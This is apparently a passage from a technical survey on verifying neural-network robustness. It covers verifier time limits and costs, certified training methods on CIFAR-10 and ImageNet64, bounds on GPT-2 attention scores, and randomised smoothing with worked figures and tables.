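Suppose a test set has 10,000 images and a verifier gets up to 1,000 seconds for each. If 500 images reach the limit without an answer, they take 500,000 seconds, or almost six days, on one machine.

Suppose that another 100 images are resolved after 400 seconds on average, none of them in under 100, and that the remaining 9,400 take 3 seconds each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the whole test takes 158 hours and leaves 5 percent of the images unresolved. With a limit of 100 seconds, it takes 25 hours and leaves 6 percent unresolved, so resolving the extra 1 percent takes 133 more hours. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the test could take up to 1,400 hours, and the higher limit would help only if some of the 500 unresolved images were resolved in that time.

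Kaulen and colleagues measured a similar saving. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, and the fronts of best results stayed the same. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures make it six- to sevenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. A short limit is therefore enough for comparing networks, and the long limit can be kept for the network that someone intends to publish or use.

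Verification time depends largely on the share of images left unresolved. In the 60,000-check test that Ladner and colleagues describe, the 2,994 unresolved checks took 832 hours in total. The wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 accounted for 398 of those hours, while the unresolved images of the narrower network at 8/255 took 37 hours.

Time limits don't explain every figure, though. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH* had 328 images that neither the attack nor the verifier settled. Running the verifier for the full 1,000 seconds on each would have taken 91 hours, but the whole verification took 75, so the verifier must have stopped before the limit on some of them. On Tiny ImageNet, it must have stopped early on most of the unsettled images.

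Splitting the images among ten machines cuts the waiting time to a tenth, but the total machine time stays the same. Some cheaper checks reduce the total as well:

- Attacking first removes the fragile images. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report that this cut the average time per digit from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Their attack settled 40 percent of the images, though, and skipping the verifier for 40 percent of the images can't explain a fivefold saving unless those images were by far the slowest.
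- A slow verifier can also stop early. Maleki and Adibi add its constraints in stages and stop as soon as a proof succeeds. Together with running a faster verifier first, this cut the running time by up to about 90 percent.
- A second verifier of the same kind adds little. Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound verifiers on a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, and they disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

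The verification competition avoids such long computations by capping the combined time limits in a problem set at six hours, which allows 21 problems at 1,000 seconds each. Its results therefore show which tool is strongest but not how much computation a full test set requires.

### One-time and repeated costs

A training loss adds computation only during training, and the finished network runs as fast as any other of its size. Verification must be repeated for every new input and every new version of the network, because a proof covers one region and one set of weights. Training and verifying the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 five times would take about 50 hours for training and 375 for verification. Checking a random 1,000 test images instead of all 10,000 would cut verification to about 38 hours and estimate certified accuracy with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

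Properties of a whole region need fewer proofs. For example, the aircraft rule about a distant, slow intruder needs one proof per network, which covers every input the rule describes.

The repeated computation matters most when a system has to certify each new input while it runs. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow for this. The bounds used in training are fast enough, but they work only on networks trained for them. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three methods, each requiring more computation than the last. The figures are percentages of all test images.

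| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 |

The IBP network would suit a camera that has to certify each photo in a few milliseconds much better than the MTL-IBP network, although MTL-IBP looks best in a published comparison. IBP training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points here, but the resulting network can be certified on more than half of all photos with about as much computation per photo as two forward passes.

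### The largest networks so far

Attack training works on full-size ImageNet photos, but certified training has only reached ImageNet64, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. Certified accuracy there at a perturbation radius of 1/255 has risen from 6.1 percent in 2018 to 14.1 percent in De Palma's 2026 work. Verifying the 50,000 test images took him about 12 days, an average of 21 seconds per image, with a limit of 600 seconds each. A full-size photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 12 times as many values, so a training run that takes four days on ImageNet64 would take about seven weeks with the same schedule.

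The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard verification is, as the problems on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, showed. Deshmukh and colleagues verified a network with 105.8 million weights that plans cargo loading for Airbus transport aircraft. They proved 4 of 10 problems and found counterexamples for the other 6, at 2.6 seconds per problem. Ten problems are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that bounds can be computed for a network of that size.

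The same study concludes that attack training works better than IBP on CIFAR-10, with 94 percent of images certified at a radius of 0.001. I would not rely on this, since *CTBENCH* found the opposite at 2/255 (about 0.008), where IBP reached 56 percent and attack training close to zero. The 94 percent is also higher than the clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH*, so it may count every image whose classification stays the same, even if that classification is wrong.

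Transformers are harder to verify because, unlike ReLU networks, they multiply values that both depend on the input. If two such values each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, an interval twice as wide. The transformers in the 2026 competition were only small image classifiers.

For language models, the bounds so far cover only parts of a network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention scores of GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights. These scores determine how much each word draws on the others. The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent products of uncertain values. Each score would need about 590,000 coefficients if written out in full. A text of 100 words has 120,000 scores in a single layer with 12 attention heads, so storing all the coefficients would take about 280 gigabytes. The method instead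 computes the bounds directly from the formula for the score, in about a second per text. It covers the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, so it doesn't guarantee which word the model will choose next. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the verifier CORA, and gives up completeness to reach that scale.

### Attack-tested and certified accuracy

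De Palma's teachers and students allow a fair comparison on large benchmarks because each pair has the same architecture. He attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. The figures are percentages from one training run.

| Data and radius | Teacher: clean | Teacher: under attack | Student: clean | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
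| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 73.3 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 34.2 | 43.8 | 32.3 | 27.9 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 14.0 |

The student's certified accuracy is 6 to 11 points lower than the teacher's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of this gap comes from images where the student withstands the attack but the verifier fails to prove robustness. Better verifiers could certify many of these images. At 8/255 and on ImageNet64, most of the gap arises because the student is less accurate under attack than the teacher, which better verifiers would not change. AutoAttack can miss violations, so the real gaps may be somewhat smaller.

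At 8/255, SortNet has the best certified accuracy, 40.4 percent, which is close to the teacher's 41.6 percent under attack. But a seven-layer network limits what attack training can achieve. With far larger networks and millions of generated training images, the best attack-trained classifiers passed 70 percent under attack at this radius by 2024, about 30 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. Certified training has gained much less from larger networks.

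### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounds altogether. It treats the network as a black box that classifies noisy copies of the input, so it works for any architecture, and its cost grows only in proportion to the cost of running the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019:

1. Choose a noise level σ, and train the network on images with that much random noise.
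2. To classify an image, make many copies of it and add a separate random number to every value of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Run the network on all the copies and output the most common class.
4. To certify the result, compute a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. Statistical tables give a limit that holds with, for example, 99.9 percent confidence.
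5. If p is above 0.5, the output stays the same for every image within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. The distance is measured in a straight line, so the certificate covers a ball rather than a cube.

The formula follows from the worst possible network. If a network assigns class A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, that share falls fastest as x moves when class A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to x's path. This boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, and the share falls to one half when x gets there, so no other arrangement of the classes can make it reach one half over a shorter distance.

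Unlike a verifier's proof, the certificate is probabilistic and applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, rather than to the original network. At 99.9 percent confidence, about one attempt in a thousand could produce a false certificate. Anyone relying on the certificate has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times on every input.

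The number of copies matters less than one might expect. The table gives the certified distance for σ = 0.25 at 99.9 percent confidence.

| Noisy copies | All copies agree | 95 percent of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

A GPU that classifies 10,000 small images per second takes 10 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of one image, and 28 hours to do so for a test set of 10,000 images. With 1,000 copies per image, the whole test takes 17 minutes, and the certified distance shrinks by only about a tenth for an image where 95 percent of the copies get the same label.

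Smoothing does poorly when every value may change a little. A change of up to ε in each of n values can have a Euclidean length of ε·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 2/255 becomes a distance of 0.43, and 8/255 becomes 1.74. Certifying a distance of 1.74 takes a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with a 2024 smoothing method at several noise levels. At 2/255, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 52.0 percent, against 64.4 percent for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the figures were 14.6 and 35.4 percent. The distance also grows with image size, so for a full-size ImageNet photo even 1/255 becomes 1.52.

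Interval bounds, unlike smoothing, work poorly for limits on straight-line distance. Within a distance of 1, any single pixel can go from black to white, so the smallest box around all images within that distance includes every possible image, and bounds over it prove nothing. Smoothing is therefore the usual choice for straight-line distance, and interval bounds for limits on how much each value can change.

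Smoothing is attractive mainly because it can handle models far too large for a verifier, although each extra noisy copy of the input requires a full run of the model. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to language models. It groups noisy versions of a prompt by meaning and discards the unhelpful ones, which gives tighter certificates and saves computing time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis and Wu) extends smoothing to models that answer questions about images, and shows that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual are enough, with little loss in the certified distance. Because these models answer in free text, a separate classifier has to sort the answers before the votes are counted, and the guarantee holds only if that classifier's error rate stays below a known limit.
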